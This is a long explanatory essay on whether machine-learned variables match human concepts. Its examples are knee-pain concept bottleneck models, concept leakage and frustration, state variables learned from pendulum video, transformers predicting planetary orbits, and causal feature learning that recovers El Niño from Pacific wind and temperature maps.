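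*Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* uses the pain score as its case study of an algorithm designed to reduce health disparities, whereas researchers suspect many other algorithms of worsening them. Other researchers have looked for causes that doctors can name. *Emergence of Deep Learning in Knee Osteoarthritis Diagnosis* describes a network that distinguishes painful from painless knees on MRI scans. Given one of each, it ranks the painful knee higher about 81% of the time. Most of the regions it highlighted contained effusion-synovitis, meaning excess fluid and an inflamed joint lining. The X-ray network may be responding to faint signs of the same inflammation, but that is a guess. *Racial disparities in pain and total knee arthroplasty across knee osteoarthritis phenotypes* (Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the disparities across subtypes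 of the disease, much as asthma researchers separated out patients with many eosinophils.

### How unnamed information gets into named concepts

Training a concept bottleneck model to predict pain is an obvious compromise, but it can cause concept leakage. If the doctors' concepts leave out something useful, the model can learn to encode the missing information in the concept values.

Imagine a model with one concept, "bone spur", and an unnamed feature that also affects pain. Each is present in half of all knees, and neither makes the other more likely. The model might learn these values:

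| Bone spur? | Unnamed feature? | Model's value for "bone spur" |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.01 |
| No | Yes | 0.10 |
| Yes | No | 0.90 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.99 |

If any value above 0.5 counts as a spur, the model's labels always match the radiologist's. But the exact value also encodes whether the unnamed feature is present, and the second stage can use that information. A radiologist would naturally read 0.90 and 0.99 as different levels of confidence that there is a spur. If she confirmed the spur by changing 0.90 to 1, the model would predict more pain, as though the unnamed feature were present too.

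Marconato and colleagues measure leakage by how much the concept values can improve predictions of something they shouldn't reveal. The "bone spur" value raises the accuracy of the best possible guess about the unnamed feature from 50% to 100%. The leakage is therefore one bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no question with even odds.

Leakage can also appear when a model is given unfamiliar images. In another example from Marconato and colleagues, a model learns the shape and size of white figures that are always in the centre of the picture. It is then given images in which the figures are nearer the top right or bottom left corner. Its values for "shape" and "size" should contain no information about position, but a second model can use them to predict the corner better than chance.

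Some researchers blame leakage on using continuous values for yes-or-no concepts. Rounding the values in the table to 0 or 1 would stop the leakage but make the prediction of pain worse. Marconato and colleagues argue that the underlying problem is that a concept's value depends on things outside the concept, whether that value is continuous or binary.

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) offers a simple check, using the same knee data and ten concepts as Koh and colleagues. Removing most of the concepts should make predictions clearly worse, because a single concept may contain little information about the outcome. If accuracy hardly changes, the remaining concept values probably contain more information than their names suggest.

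### Why matching the labels isn't enough

A model can match every label and still use a concept differently from the people who read its explanations. Marconato and colleagues therefore base their definition of alignment on their test of changing one familiar factor at a time, as if turning knobs. They call the test a name transfer game because the person is trying to work out which variable deserves which name. In symbols, each of the model's variables must have the form

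Mⱼ = μⱼ(Gᵢ, Nⱼ)

where Gᵢ is a single factor that the person understands, Nⱼ is random noise, and μⱼ is the rule that turns them into the model's value. The definition has two conditions:

- *Only one factor matters.* The "bone spur" value above fails, because it rises from 0.90 to 0.99 when the unnamed feature appears.
- *The value moves, on average, in one direction.* A variable that gave joint gaps of 1, 2, 3 and 4 millimetres the values 3, 1, 4 and 2 would depend only on the gap, but a doctor couldn't easily tell what a change in it meant.

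Matching labels is a weaker test because it covers only the combinations of features that occur in the data. If spurs and narrowing usually appear together, a "spur" variable that partly responds to narrowing will still match most labels. Changing only the narrowing would show that the variable responds to it. The labels may also come from someone who uses the word "spur" differently from the doctor reading the explanation.

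Some factors affect each other. Heating a piece of metal changes its colour, so an aligned model's variables for temperature and colour should both change. But the model's causal links can still be wrong. If its internal graph has no arrow from temperature to colour, setting the temperature variable directly will leave the colour variable unchanged, and anyone who relies on the variables' familiar names will wrongly expect it to change.

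Alignment is hard to test on knees because nobody can add a bone spur to a patient without changing anything else. Researchers would need edited or simulated X-rays, which might be unrealistic in ways that affect the model. A badly aligned model may also need many more labels. Marconato and colleagues estimate that matching it to a set of yes-or-no concepts could take up to 2ˡ labelled examples, where l is the number of concepts. For ten concepts, that is 1,024, compared with roughly ten if the model is already aligned.

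They know of only one kind of concept model, GlanceNets, that is trained explicitly for alignment. GlanceNets also make no prediction when an image contains something unfamiliar. But they are trained to match the factors that produced the image, which may not be the user's concepts.

Alignment also doesn't make a list of concepts complete. A perfectly aligned model with the radiologists' ten concepts would have no leakage, so it couldn't use the unnamed feature.

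### Testing for a missing concept

Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, propose a way to detect that a concept is missing. They compare two named concepts with a feature that a network has found without labels. If the named concepts go together, the feature should be related to both in the same direction. If they oppose each other, it should go with one and against the other. The three are "frustrated", a term from the physics of magnets, when the signs don't fit:

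sign(Z₁₂) ≠ sign(S₁ⱼ × S₂ⱼ)

Z₁₂ is the similarity between the two named concepts, and S₁ⱼ and S₂ⱼ are their similarities to feature j. For example, the rule detects frustration if Z₁₂ is negative but S₁ⱼ and S₂ⱼ are both positive.

To calculate the similarities, Parisini and colleagues train three models on the same internal representation, a long list of numbers describing each input. A concept bottleneck model finds a direction in the representation for each named concept. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks the representation into many simpler parts, finds directions without using names. They use the third model, an ordinary classifier, to see which directions matter for the task. Two directions count as similar if moving along either one changes the classifier's prediction in the same way, especially when the classifier is uncertain.

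They illustrate the idea with a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and describes every place by its distances from the North and South Poles. On the surface, moving towards one pole means moving away from the other. But on a round Earth, going underground brings the traveller closer to both. If the Earth's radius is 1, d is the depth and θ is the angle from the North Pole, the two distances are (1 − d)θ and (1 − d)(π − θ). At the equator, both are 1.57 on the surface and 0.79 halfway to the centre. The traveller lacks the concept of depth, which on a flat Earth would not affect either distance.

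Parisini and colleagues simulated each kind of Earth 50 times. The models had to predict whether a buried treasure lay within a certain distance of a fixed point. The frustration score was significantly higher on the round Earth (P = 0.005). An ordinary similarity measure, which left out the task, didn't reliably distinguish the two (P = 0.12).

The story doesn't fully explain why the simulations produced different scores. The two distances are perfectly opposed at any single depth, but the simulation includes every depth from the surface to the centre. Points deep underground are close to both poles, so across the whole simulation the distances have a slightly positive correlation, about 0.14. Both are negatively correlated with depth, which is consistent with that positive correlation. The raw correlations therefore show frustration only if one keeps the surface traveller's belief that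 the distances are opposed.

In a second set of simulations, Parisini and colleagues generated 600 artificial datasets in which the hidden concepts reinforced the relationships among the known ones, opposed them or had no connection with them. Concept bottleneck models were least accurate when the hidden concepts opposed the known ones. Ordinary networks did about equally well whether the hidden concepts reinforced or opposed the known ones, so the opposition hadn't made the task itself harder.

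They also derived the highest accuracy that a model restricted to the known concepts could reach in this artificial setting:

accuracy = ½ + (1/π) arctan(s/r)

Here s is the size of the signal that the known concepts can supply, and r is the size of everything they can't predict. If the two are equal, the limit is 75%. If s is three times r, the limit rises to about 90%. A hidden concept that acts in the opposite direction to the known ones can cancel part of their signal, which lowers s.

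In the tests on real data, one task was to detect sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines, using positive sentiment, negative sentiment and sentiment intensity as the concepts. The other was to tell gulls from terns in 887 photographs, using white upperparts, a gull-like shape and a solid wing pattern. The researchers first left out the third concept and then added it. In both tasks, adding it reduced the frustration between the other two.

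This evidence is encouraging but limited. The P value was 0.0488, just under the usual cutoff of 0.05, and came from ten overlapping splits of the same data. The researchers had also chosen sets of three concepts that they already knew to be frustrated. They showed that the score falls when someone supplies the right missing concept, but they didn't use the score to discover an unknown one.

The sign rule might well miss whatever the pain network found in knees. The learned pain score tends to rise with the grade and with bone spurs, which also rise together, so all the signs probably agree. The rule detects missing concepts only when they disturb the relationships between known ones. A simpler comparison of how well the doctors' features and an unrestricted network predict pain was enough to suggest that the doctors' list was incomplete.

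### Choosing between the list and the score

If a hospital limits its AI to the concepts on the radiologists' list, staff can check each one and correct mistakes. But a system that reproduces the grade perfectly will also miss whatever the grade misses. An auditor could find every bone spur correctly labelled even though the AI rated the disease as mild in a patient with severe pain. Correcting the concepts wouldn't help, because none of them would be wrong. The patient would understand the explanation, but if they challenged it, the X-ray report would support the hospital.

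Doctors might then attribute the pain to stress, or prescribe painkillers when they should be considering surgery. In the Osteoarthritis Initiative, Black patients were less likely than others to have had knee surgery and had about twice the odds of taking opioids. The grade may have contributed to these differences, though the data can't show how much.

The learned score might bring some of these patients to a surgeon's attention. But the surgeon wouldn't know whether the operation would remove whatever had raised the score. A doctor who thought the score was wrong would have no concept to correct, and if a new X-ray machine made the score unreliable, staff might not know what to check. A patient refused surgery because of a low score would have little to dispute except the number.

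A clinical trial could partly compensate for this by testing whether patients with high scores benefit from surgery, even if no one can name the feature responsible. The result would support a rule for choosing patients, but would be less useful for patients or equipment unlike those in the trial.

Researchers have also tried to combine named concepts with the accuracy of an unrestricted network. Koh and colleagues discuss supplementing the concepts with a direct path from the X-ray to the prediction. But that path may contain its own information about bone spurs, so correcting the "spur" value no longer removes all of the spurs' influence on the prediction. In *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcinkevičs et al. (2023) instead adjust ordinary networks to respond properly when someone corrects a concept. On chest X-rays, the adjusted networks responded to corrections as well as concept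 bottleneck models did and made better predictions. Doctors could correct the concepts they knew, but the other information in the network would still be unnamed.

The pain score's developers suggest giving doctors the score and its heat map as an aid. A hospital could then investigate patients whose score and grade disagree. It would have to limit this to large disagreements, because even when divided into five levels, the score matched the grade for only 49% of knees. MRI scans of those patients might show whether the network had detected something new or something doctors could already name but couldn't see on an X-ray.

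## Pendulums and planets: physical variables found by machines

It isn't yet possible to tell whether the knee network found a real cause of pain, because nobody fully understands what makes knees hurt. Physicists do fully understand how a pendulum swings and how a planet orbits the sun, so researchers can compare the variables a machine finds in these systems with the ones in textbooks and the ones most people have in mind.

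### Impetus, a popular idea that is wrong

Suppose a ball rolls through a curved tube lying flat on a table. Once it leaves the tube, nothing pushes it sideways, so it travels in a straight line. In *Curvilinear motion in the absence of external forces* (1980), McCloskey, Caramazza and Green asked students at Johns Hopkins University to draw the path, and many drew a curve. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Naive physics*, 33% made this mistake for a C-shaped tube, 51% for a spiral one, and 30% for a ball whirled on a string that breaks. Many of the students who got it wrong had completed a physics course. Their answers resemble a medieval theory in which a moving body carries an "impetus" that keeps it going and gradually runs out.

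If one ball leaves a curved tube and another leaves a straight tube at the same speed and in the same direction, they follow the same path. The theory of curved impetus predicts different paths. The tube's shape affects a ball's later path only by changing its velocity at the exit. Many people share the concept of curved impetus, but it doesn't correspond to anything that affects the ball.

People may not hold this theory firmly. Cooke and Breedin found that people's drawings and explanations changed with how a problem was displayed and the kind of answer required, and found little evidence that either came from an impetus theory. When told that the spiral is a garden hose, people correctly expect the water to come out straight. In *The Motor System Does Not Use a Curvilinear Impetus Belief*, people also did better when they had to catch a real ball coming out of the tube. *Different Physical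 Intuitions Between Tasks, Not Domains* suggests that people have several systems of physical knowledge, some more accurate than others, and select one to suit the task. This complicates any plan to explain motion in "human concepts", because the concepts that guide a person's hands may be more accurate than the ones they use to understand an explanation.

A wrong concept can also be a starting point for a better one. For *Impetus-Like Reasoning as Continuous with Newtonian Physics*, Robertson, Goodhew and colleagues (2021) asked 577 students at three American universities about the forces on a swinging pendulum. One student wrote that a "force of movement" keeps the ball going. Others said that an earlier push had started the motion but no longer acted, or that the ball's momentum kept it moving. Robertson and colleagues see these answers as steps from impetus towards Newtonian physics.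 If they are right, an AI could lead its readers from impetus to momentum, which does persist when no force acts. But their argument is theoretical, and they were still developing teaching materials based on it.

### Finding variables in video

Physicists use a set of state variables to describe a system's condition completely and without redundancy. A simple pendulum needs two, usually its angle and its angular velocity, which is how fast the angle is changing. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, tried to find such variables from video alone. Each frame contained 49,152 numbers describing the colours of its pixels, but a single frame can't show how fast anything is moving, so they used frames in pairs. Their method has three steps:

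1. *Predict the next frames.* A neural network compresses two frames into a shorter list of numbers, then uses the list to produce the next two frames.
2. *Count the variables.* An algorithm treats each list as a point in space and checks how quickly the number of neighbouring points grows with distance. Doubling the distance doubles the number of neighbours if the points lie along a line and quadruples it if they lie on a surface. With n independent variables, the number grows by a factor of 2ⁿ.
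3. *Compress to that number.* A second network reduces each list to exactly n numbers, from which it must be able to rebuild the list. Chen and colleagues call these numbers neural state variables. They needed the second network because the first one's predictions broke down when they shrank its list directly.

They tried the method on nine systems: an object moving in a circle, a single pendulum, rigid and elastic double pendulums, a swinging stick, spreading waves like those in some chemical reactions, a lava lamp, flames, and an air dancer (the inflatable figure that flaps outside shops). The variable counts were right wherever physicists knew the answer, such as two for the single pendulum, four for the rigid double pendulum and six for the elastic one.

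Chen and colleagues, however, used prior knowledge of physics when they rounded each estimate to the nearest even number, because positions and velocities come in pairs. The unrounded estimates can be less convincing. *Aligning AI-driven Discovery with Human Intuition* (Zhang, Goldfeder and Lipson, 2026) reran the method with a 64-number list in the first step and got 4.46 for the elastic pendulum, which rounds to four rather than six. For the lava lamp, the rerun gave 5.05 and the paper's own newer method gave 4.99. Rounding to even numbers would turn these nearly identical estimates into six and four.

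The compact neural state variables were useful for long forecasts, in which the network feeds each prediction back in as the next input. With longer lists of variables, the predicted double pendulums soon blurred or disappeared. Passing the predictions through the compact variables kept the pendulums recognisable for much longer, although it made each step less accurate. The best forecasts used the long list for a few steps at a time and the compact variables in between.

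But a person looking at the variables wouldn't recognise quantities such as angle or velocity in them. To check what the variables contained, Chen and colleagues trained another network to convert them into ordinary physical quantities, using the correct values for 30% of the data. Its estimates for the single pendulum were off by about 6 degrees in angle and 43 degrees per second in velocity. A standard statistical compression to two numbers gave errors of at least 20 degrees and 135 degrees per second, so the neural variables had kept much more information about angle and velocity. Nobody could train such a network for the lava lamp, because nobody knows which quantities it should estimate.

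### Why the count doesn't fix the variables

Knowing that a pendulum has two state variables doesn't determine which two. As with the flows from the two bath taps, the sum and difference contain the same information as the original pair. With a pendulum, even the laws of motion can look the same. Let θ be the angle and ω the angular velocity, and measure time in units that make a full swing last 2π. For small swings, the rates of change, marked with a prime, are:

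θ′ = ω
ω′ = −θ

Now define s = θ + ω and d = θ − ω. The original pair is easy to recover, since θ = (s + d)/2 and ω = (s − d)/2. The rates of change of the new pair are:

d′ = s
s′ = −d

These are the same equations with different letters. A machine that selected variables only for accurate predictions and simple laws could equally well choose angle and velocity or their difference and sum. For larger swings, the original variables are simpler. The second law is then ω′ = −sin θ, and when the laws are rewritten for the new pair, both equations contain an extra term, sin((s + d)/2).

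Chen and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both give kinetic and potential energy as another alternative pair, but this example doesn't quite work. For small swings the two energies are proportional to ω² and θ², and squaring removes the signs. A pendulum 10 degrees to the right and moving right has the same energies as one 10 degrees to the right and moving left. The first is about to slow down and the second is about to speed up, so knowing the two energies isn't even enough to predict their next values. The variables would also have to include which side the pendulum is on and which way it is moving.

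Interventions do not settle the matter, because whether an intervention is clean depends partly on the variables one has already chosen. A quick flick raises a pendulum's velocity before its angle has time to change, so a physicist would call it a clean intervention on one variable. Someone who thought in sums and differences would say it changed two, since it raises s (angle plus velocity) and lowers d (angle minus velocity). To raise s alone by two units, they would have to raise the angle and the velocity by one unit each at the same instant, which the physicist would count as intervening on two variables.

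*Green and grue causal variables* examines how far the ability to intervene, or a preference for simpler systems, can help us choose between such descriptions. Its title refers to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. "Green" would seem as contrived to someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart, "bleen", as "grue" seems to us.

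The tools we have give some help in choosing between sets of variables. Anyone can flick a pendulum, but changing s alone would take special equipment, so angle and velocity are the more practical pair. The choice depends on which tools are available. For a bath with two taps, the natural variables are the hot and cold flows, but for one with a mixer that controls flow and temperature separately, total flow is one of them. Tools don't help with the planets, because no one has a suitable one.

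Interventions can at least rule out some bad choices of variable. *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* proposes that an intervention is well defined only if the effect of interest is well defined and the intervention is a suitable way to identify it. "Raise the pendulum's kinetic energy" fails because a push in either direction would do it, and the two pushes have different results. "Lower total cholesterol" fails for the same reason, since there are different ways to do it and their results differ.

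Other researchers get a unique answer by making an extra assumption. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025) define a standard called component-wise identifiability, which requires each learned variable to be a reversible function of exactly one true variable. Angle and velocity could appear in a different order or on a different scale, but their sum and difference would not meet the standard. For a class of models that describes how image generators combine concepts, they prove that learned variables can meet it under certain conditions, mainly that the true causal model has the fewest connections of all the models that fit. Even this assumption wouldn't be enough for a pendulum with small swings, because angle and velocity need just two connections, and so do their sum and difference.

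### Making the variables look familiar

Zhang and colleagues noticed that Chen's variables often jumped from one frame to the next even though the pendulum itself moved smoothly. Their own method keeps the overall plan of predicting, counting and compressing but adds two requirements that they consider typical of the variables people use:

- *Simple dynamics.* A small neural network must be able to predict the next values of the variables from the current ones.
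- *Smoothness.* A penalty discourages sudden changes in each variable, in its rate of change, and in two further rates of change beyond that. The method first puts every variable on the same scale, since the network could otherwise reduce the penalty by making all its numbers tiny.

The counts improved, with estimates of 2.17 for the single pendulum, 4.02 for the rigid double pendulum and 6.00 for the elastic one. Zhang and colleagues then measured how closely the variables resembled the ones humans use.

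| Measure | Single pendulum: Chen's method | Single pendulum: Zhang's method | Elastic pendulum: Chen's method | Elastic pendulum: Zhang's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roughness (lower is better) | 177.8 | 1.1 | 35.6 | 4.9 |
| Information shared with human variables (higher is better) | 0.48 | 0.68 | 2.05 | 2.08 |
| Error of the best formula found (lower is better) | 0.34 | 0.006 | 0.20 | 0.012 |

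The low roughness is expected, because the training penalised roughness directly. The shared information rose clearly for the single pendulum, but for both double pendulums the improvement was smaller than the variation between runs. The most impressive result is in the last row, where a search program found formulas for the new machine variables in terms of the human ones, using only sines, addition, subtraction and multiplication, but failed to do so for the old machine variables.

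A formula isn't necessarily an explanation, though. This is the one for the first variable of the single pendulum:

z = (0.27 − 0.15 sin(θ + 1.48)) sin(2θ − 0.9) − 0.74 sin θ − 0.26

No textbook uses this quantity, and an engineer who saw that z had reached 0.3 would need a computer to work out where the pendulum was. Plotting the two variables against each other helps more, because the points form a ring in which the direction from the centre indicates the angle and the distance indicates the velocity. Some of the mismatch may be unavoidable for a pendulum that can swing over the top, since its angle jumps from 360 degrees to zero and the penalty discourages jumps.

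Zhang and colleagues accept that their variables may not match human ones exactly, and they leave open when data can identify a single set. It is also unclear whether favouring smooth variables leads to the true ones or only to familiar ones. Smoothness has some connection with the truth, because the position and speed of a swinging weight do change gradually. But the sum and difference of angle and velocity are just as smooth, and so is a slowly fading impetus, which fails because it predicts the wrong path. Some real causes are also abrupt, such as a collision or the opening of a valve, and a method that penalises sudden changes might blur or miss them.

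Smoothness is therefore best for choosing among descriptions that predict equally well. The smoothest descriptions are the easiest for a person to follow, which is useful for oversight, but an overseer can't use smoothness to tell which variables would respond cleanly to an intervention. Accuracy was also slightly lower, since the reconstructed images of the double pendulum's arm and the flames were less sharp than those from Chen's method.

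### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In the early 17th century, the astronomer Johannes Kepler described each planet's orbit as an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force that depends on the masses of the planet and the sun, m₁ and m₂, and on the distance r between them:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* whether a neural network trained only to predict orbits would discover Newton's laws. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

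They then tested what the network had learned by training it on new tasks with only a few examples. A physicist who knows a planet's position, velocity and mass can quickly learn to calculate any simple function of them. If the network had organised its knowledge around the same quantities, it should have learned such tasks quickly too. Across 100 of these tasks, it often gave similar answers for very different physical states and different answers for similar ones.

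The model also did badly when Vafa and colleagues trained it to predict the force on each planet in our own solar system, with 1% of the true forces as examples. They then trained it further on 10,000 solar systems, used a search program to find a formula for its predictions in five separate samples, and got five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't include distance. Under Newton's law, moving a planet twice as far from the sun cuts the force to a quarter, but under this formula the force stays the same. For a comparison model that received the true positions, velocities and masses, the search found Newton's law every time.

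A formula search will return something odd whenever the predictions are poor, so the strange formulas don't show that the network stores five theories of gravity. The failure on the new tasks is better evidence. A similar result for the board game Othello suggests how that failure might arise. Networks trained to predict moves nearly always chose legal ones, which required only part of the board. When one of them had to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong one that allowed the same legal moves as the right one.

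Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) replied in *From Kepler to Newton* that details of the training explain much of the failure. Vafa's network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate labels, and at the start of training its internal codes for neighbouring labels were no more alike than those for distant ones. Even after training, the best simple formula for recovering a coordinate from its code had an R² of only 0.86. Such an inaccurate representation of position makes it hard to calculate distances, and harder still to calculate forces. Liu and colleagues instead supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added random noise to them during training, so that their network learned to recover from its own small errors.

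Their second change was to limit how much of the past the network could see. Newton's law needs only two positions, because over a short time step Δt:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

They trained networks that took different numbers of past positions as input, and used linear probes to look inside them for the forces in Newton's account and the dimensions of the ellipse in Kepler's.

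| Past positions visible | R² for force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The network given 100 positions made better long-range predictions, because an error in any one position matters less when a curve is fitted to many. A developer who chose a network by accuracy alone would therefore have picked the one that represented ellipses more precisely than forces.

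Liu and colleagues show that a transformer can represent forces, but not that it uses them. As Vafa and colleagues point out, a probe can find several kinds of information in a network without showing which the network uses. Overwriting the internal value for force would test whether it is a model cause. The new experiments were also simpler, with one planet, a fixed sun of constant mass and a single time step. The researchers knew to try limiting the transformer to two positions because they already knew Newton's law. In an unfamiliar system with delayed effects, the same limit could hide a real cause.

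Kepler's and Newton's variables are two equivalent descriptions of an orbit. Once the sun's mass is known, a planet's position and velocity determine its ellipse and its place on it, and the ellipse and place determine the position and velocity if the direction of travel is also known. The two descriptions change differently when something pushes the planet. Suppose a body moves in a circle and a push makes it 10% faster without changing its direction. At that moment, only the velocity changes in Newton's description, whereas in Kepler's the orbit becomes 27% longer from end to end, its eccentricity rises from 0 to 0.21, and each circuit takes 42% more time. A network that fitted one ellipse to the last 100 positions would also mix positions from before and after the push, while one that used only the last two would soon be using only positions from after it. Liu and colleagues speculate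 that networks that learn mechanisms will perform better in situations unlike their training data.

### What each vocabulary offers an operator

Explanations that use everyday concepts of motion could be dangerous. Suppose an AI on a building site warns that a load swinging in a circle will "carry on round" if its cable snaps. Many workers would believe this, and some might stand in the straight path the load would actually take.

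The concepts of trained physicists are much safer. If a camera slips and the system reports that a pendulum is at 40 degrees when it is hanging straight down, anyone can see the mistake. Engineers can even describe a satellite's motion in two ways. Position and velocity suit planning thruster burns, which change velocity, while the dimensions of the elliptical orbit suit forecasting where the satellite will be next month. Little is lost, because each description can be converted exactly into the other. For a lava lamp or a flame, however, physicists have no agreed short list of variables, and naming each machine variable after the nearest familiar quantity could mislead operators.

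Leaving the machine's variables unnamed avoids that mistake and can make long forecasts more stable. But, as with the knee pain score, an operator who doubted a value would have no familiar concept to check or correct. Retraining could also produce a different set of variables that predicts equally well. Accident investigators comparing explanations from before and after retraining might then be unable to tell whether the system had begun to model the motion differently or had only changed its coordinates.

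## El Niño: a causal variable that matches a human concept

Every few years the surface of the eastern Pacific becomes unusually warm. People call this El Niño, and its cold counterpart La Niña. Winds along the equator normally push surface water west, so cold, nutrient-rich water rises off South America. When the winds weaken, less cold water rises and the eastern Pacific warms, which can bring droughts, floods and poor fishing. The machine variables for the pendulum matched no human concept, but when researchers applied a different method to maps of Pacific winds and sea temperatures, two of the categories it produced closely matched El Niño and La Niña.

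### Grouping states by their effects

*Visual Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2014) introduced causal feature learning, a method for cases where nobody yet knows which variables matter. The method starts from many detailed measurements, such as the pixels of an image. It groups two detailed states together if setting the system to either one would have the same effect on a chosen outcome. Each group becomes one value of a macrovariable.

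As with total cholesterol, the right groups depend on the outcome. Chalupka and colleagues point out that seeing a barometer may cause someone to pack an umbrella. "High" and "low" readings therefore belong in separate groups if the outcome is umbrellas, but in the same group if it is rain, because the reading doesn't affect rain.

Nobody can test every possible image, so the method begins with ordinary observations. In the main example, an observer sometimes reacts to images that may contain a horizontal bar, a vertical bar, both or neither. Horizontal bars make a reaction more likely. Vertical bars have no effect on the reaction, but a hidden factor produces them and also makes a reaction more likely. As an illustration, the chance of a reaction might start at 10%, with a horizontal bar adding 40 percentage points and the hidden factor, present half the time, adding 30.

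| Bars in the image | Chance of a reaction when the image occurs naturally | Chance of a reaction when an experimenter inserts the image |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 25% |
| Vertical only | 40% | 25% |
| Horizontal only | 50% | 65% |
| Both | 80% | 65% |

The experimenter's choice of image has no connection with the hidden factor, which therefore adds 15 points on average whatever the image shows. Observation gives four groups of images and experiment gives two, each made by joining two of the four. The causal coarsening theorem proves that this happens in almost all cases: images that predict the outcome equally well also affect it equally. Researchers can therefore proceed in four steps:

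1. Group the images by how often the outcome follows them in ordinary data.
2. Test one image from each group in an experiment.
3. Merge the groups whose images turn out to have the same effect.
4. Train a neural network to assign new images to the merged groups.

Four experiments are enough here, however many images there are.

The words "almost all" exclude exact coincidences. If the hidden factor added 40 points instead of 30, images with only a vertical bar and images with only a horizontal bar would both precede a reaction 50% of the time. Someone who only observed would put them in one group, although an experimenter would find effects of 30% and 70%. An exact tie is extremely unlikely, but with limited data a near-tie could cause the same mistake.

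Chalupka and colleagues also trained a network to edit images so that their effect on the observer changed. About 40% of its edits failed at first, and 6% failed after twenty rounds of experiments on the images it had edited. The groups from the first experiments evidently needed refining, even though the cause was as simple as a bar.

In *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015), Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt extended the method to outcomes that also consist of many measurements. The extended method groups two outcomes together if every intervention makes them equally likely, which gives the coarsest description that keeps all the causal information. They tested it on 100 simulated neurons, some of which often fired in a strong rhythm unrelated to the image. Ordinary clustering, which groups things that look alike, would have split the true categories according to this rhythm, but the new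 method did not.

### Finding El Niño without labels

In *Unsupervised Discovery of El Niño Using Causal Feature Learning*, Chalupka, Bischoff and colleagues (2016) tried a revised version of the method on 36 years of Pacific weather data. They used 13,140 wind maps and as many sea-temperature maps. Each map showed weekly averages at 495 points, and none was labeled as El Niño or La Niña.

The researchers trained a neural network to predict each week's temperature map from that week's wind map. They sorted the wind maps into four groups, so that maps in the same group led to similar predictions. They then estimated how common each kind of temperature map was under each wind group, and used these estimates to sort the temperature maps into four groups. They named the groups only afterwards.

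| Wind pattern | Cold coastal water | El Niño | La Niña | Warm coastal water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusually easterly at the equator | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Unusually westerly at the equator | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 |
| Easterly north of the equator | about 1/10 | 0 | 1/4 | about 2/3 |
| Easterly south of the equator | 3/4 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

The El Niño group appeared only with unusually westerly winds at the equator, as the textbook account would suggest.

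To justify the names, the researchers used a standard measure, the sea temperature in a region of the central Pacific called Niño 3.4. The US weather agency NOAA declares an El Niño when the three-month average there is more than 0.5°C above normal. About 75% of the weeks in the El Niño group passed that threshold, and about 25% passed the 1.5°C threshold for a strong event. For La Niña, the corresponding figures were about 85% and 50%. The match is good but not exact, and the comparison used single weeks rather than the three-month averages in the official definition.

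Several checks suggest the match wasn't luck. Ordinary clustering of the temperature maps, without the winds, had trouble separating El Niño even with 16 groups. Shuffling the weeks, so that winds and temperatures no longer matched, made El Niño disappear from the results. With more than four groups, the method divided El Niño into smaller groups nested inside one another. The category therefore seems to depend on how the ocean and wind are related, as well as on the pattern of warm water.

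People still contributed a good deal. The researchers chose the equatorial Pacific, treated wind as the cause and temperature as the effect, and compared maps from the same week because climate experts considered this a reasonable start. They call the choice of four groups "rather arbitrary". Even the maps came partly from a climate model that scientists had fitted to measurements.

### What observations of the Pacific can't show

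The researchers observed the winds but did not change them, so the study's groups correspond to the first step of the bar example, before any experiment, and some might need merging. Chalupka and colleagues suggest running experiments in a detailed climate model, for instance to test whether changing the winds from one pattern to another makes El Niño more likely.

Sea temperature also changes air pressure, which changes the wind, and the coarsening theorem covers only systems without such feedback. The researchers write that two wind maps in the same group are "guaranteed" to have the same effect on the sea, just as the method would never mix LDL with HDL, but that guarantee doesn't yet extend to the Pacific. Their algorithm also compares only the average temperature map that follows each wind pattern, so it could group two patterns with the same average even if one led to extremes more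 often.

Moreover, this study treats El Niño as an effect of the winds. Even a successful experiment on the winds would show that they cause El Niño, not that El Niño causes drought. Testing whether El Niño causes drought would mean grouping temperature maps by their effects on rainfall, and those groups might differ from the ones in this study.

### A test for any summary

Causal abstraction, the kind of grouping that makes temperature a good causal variable, has an exact test that applies to any coarse description, whether a machine or a person came up with it. There are two ways to work out the result of an intervention. One can intervene in the detailed model and then summarise the outcome, or summarise the intervention first and carry it out in the coarse model. The coarse model passes if both routes always give the same answer:

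τ(L(i)) = H(ω(i))

L(i) is the detailed outcome of intervention i, τ summarises that outcome, ω translates the intervention into coarse terms, and H gives the coarse model's outcome. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, which states the condition in terms of probabilities, uses the example of heating a gas. One could calculate the new motion of every molecule, about 10²² per litre, and derive the temperature and pressure from those motions. The paper calls the relation an exact transformation when reasoning directly about temperature and pressure gives the same result.

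In a smaller example with invented numbers, easterly winds can be weak or strong, and centred north or south of the equator.

| Winds set by intervention | Resulting sea temperature | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, northern | 1.2°C above normal | Warm |
| Weak, southern | 0.9°C above normal | Warm |
| Strong, northern | 0.8°C below normal | Cool |
| Strong, southern | 1.1°C below normal | Cool |

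Grouping the winds by strength passes the test. Setting weak northern winds gives 1.2°C, which is summarized as "warm". Summarizing the wind first turns "weak northern" into "weak", and the coarse rule "weak winds make the sea warm" also gives "warm". The two methods also agree for the other three wind states.

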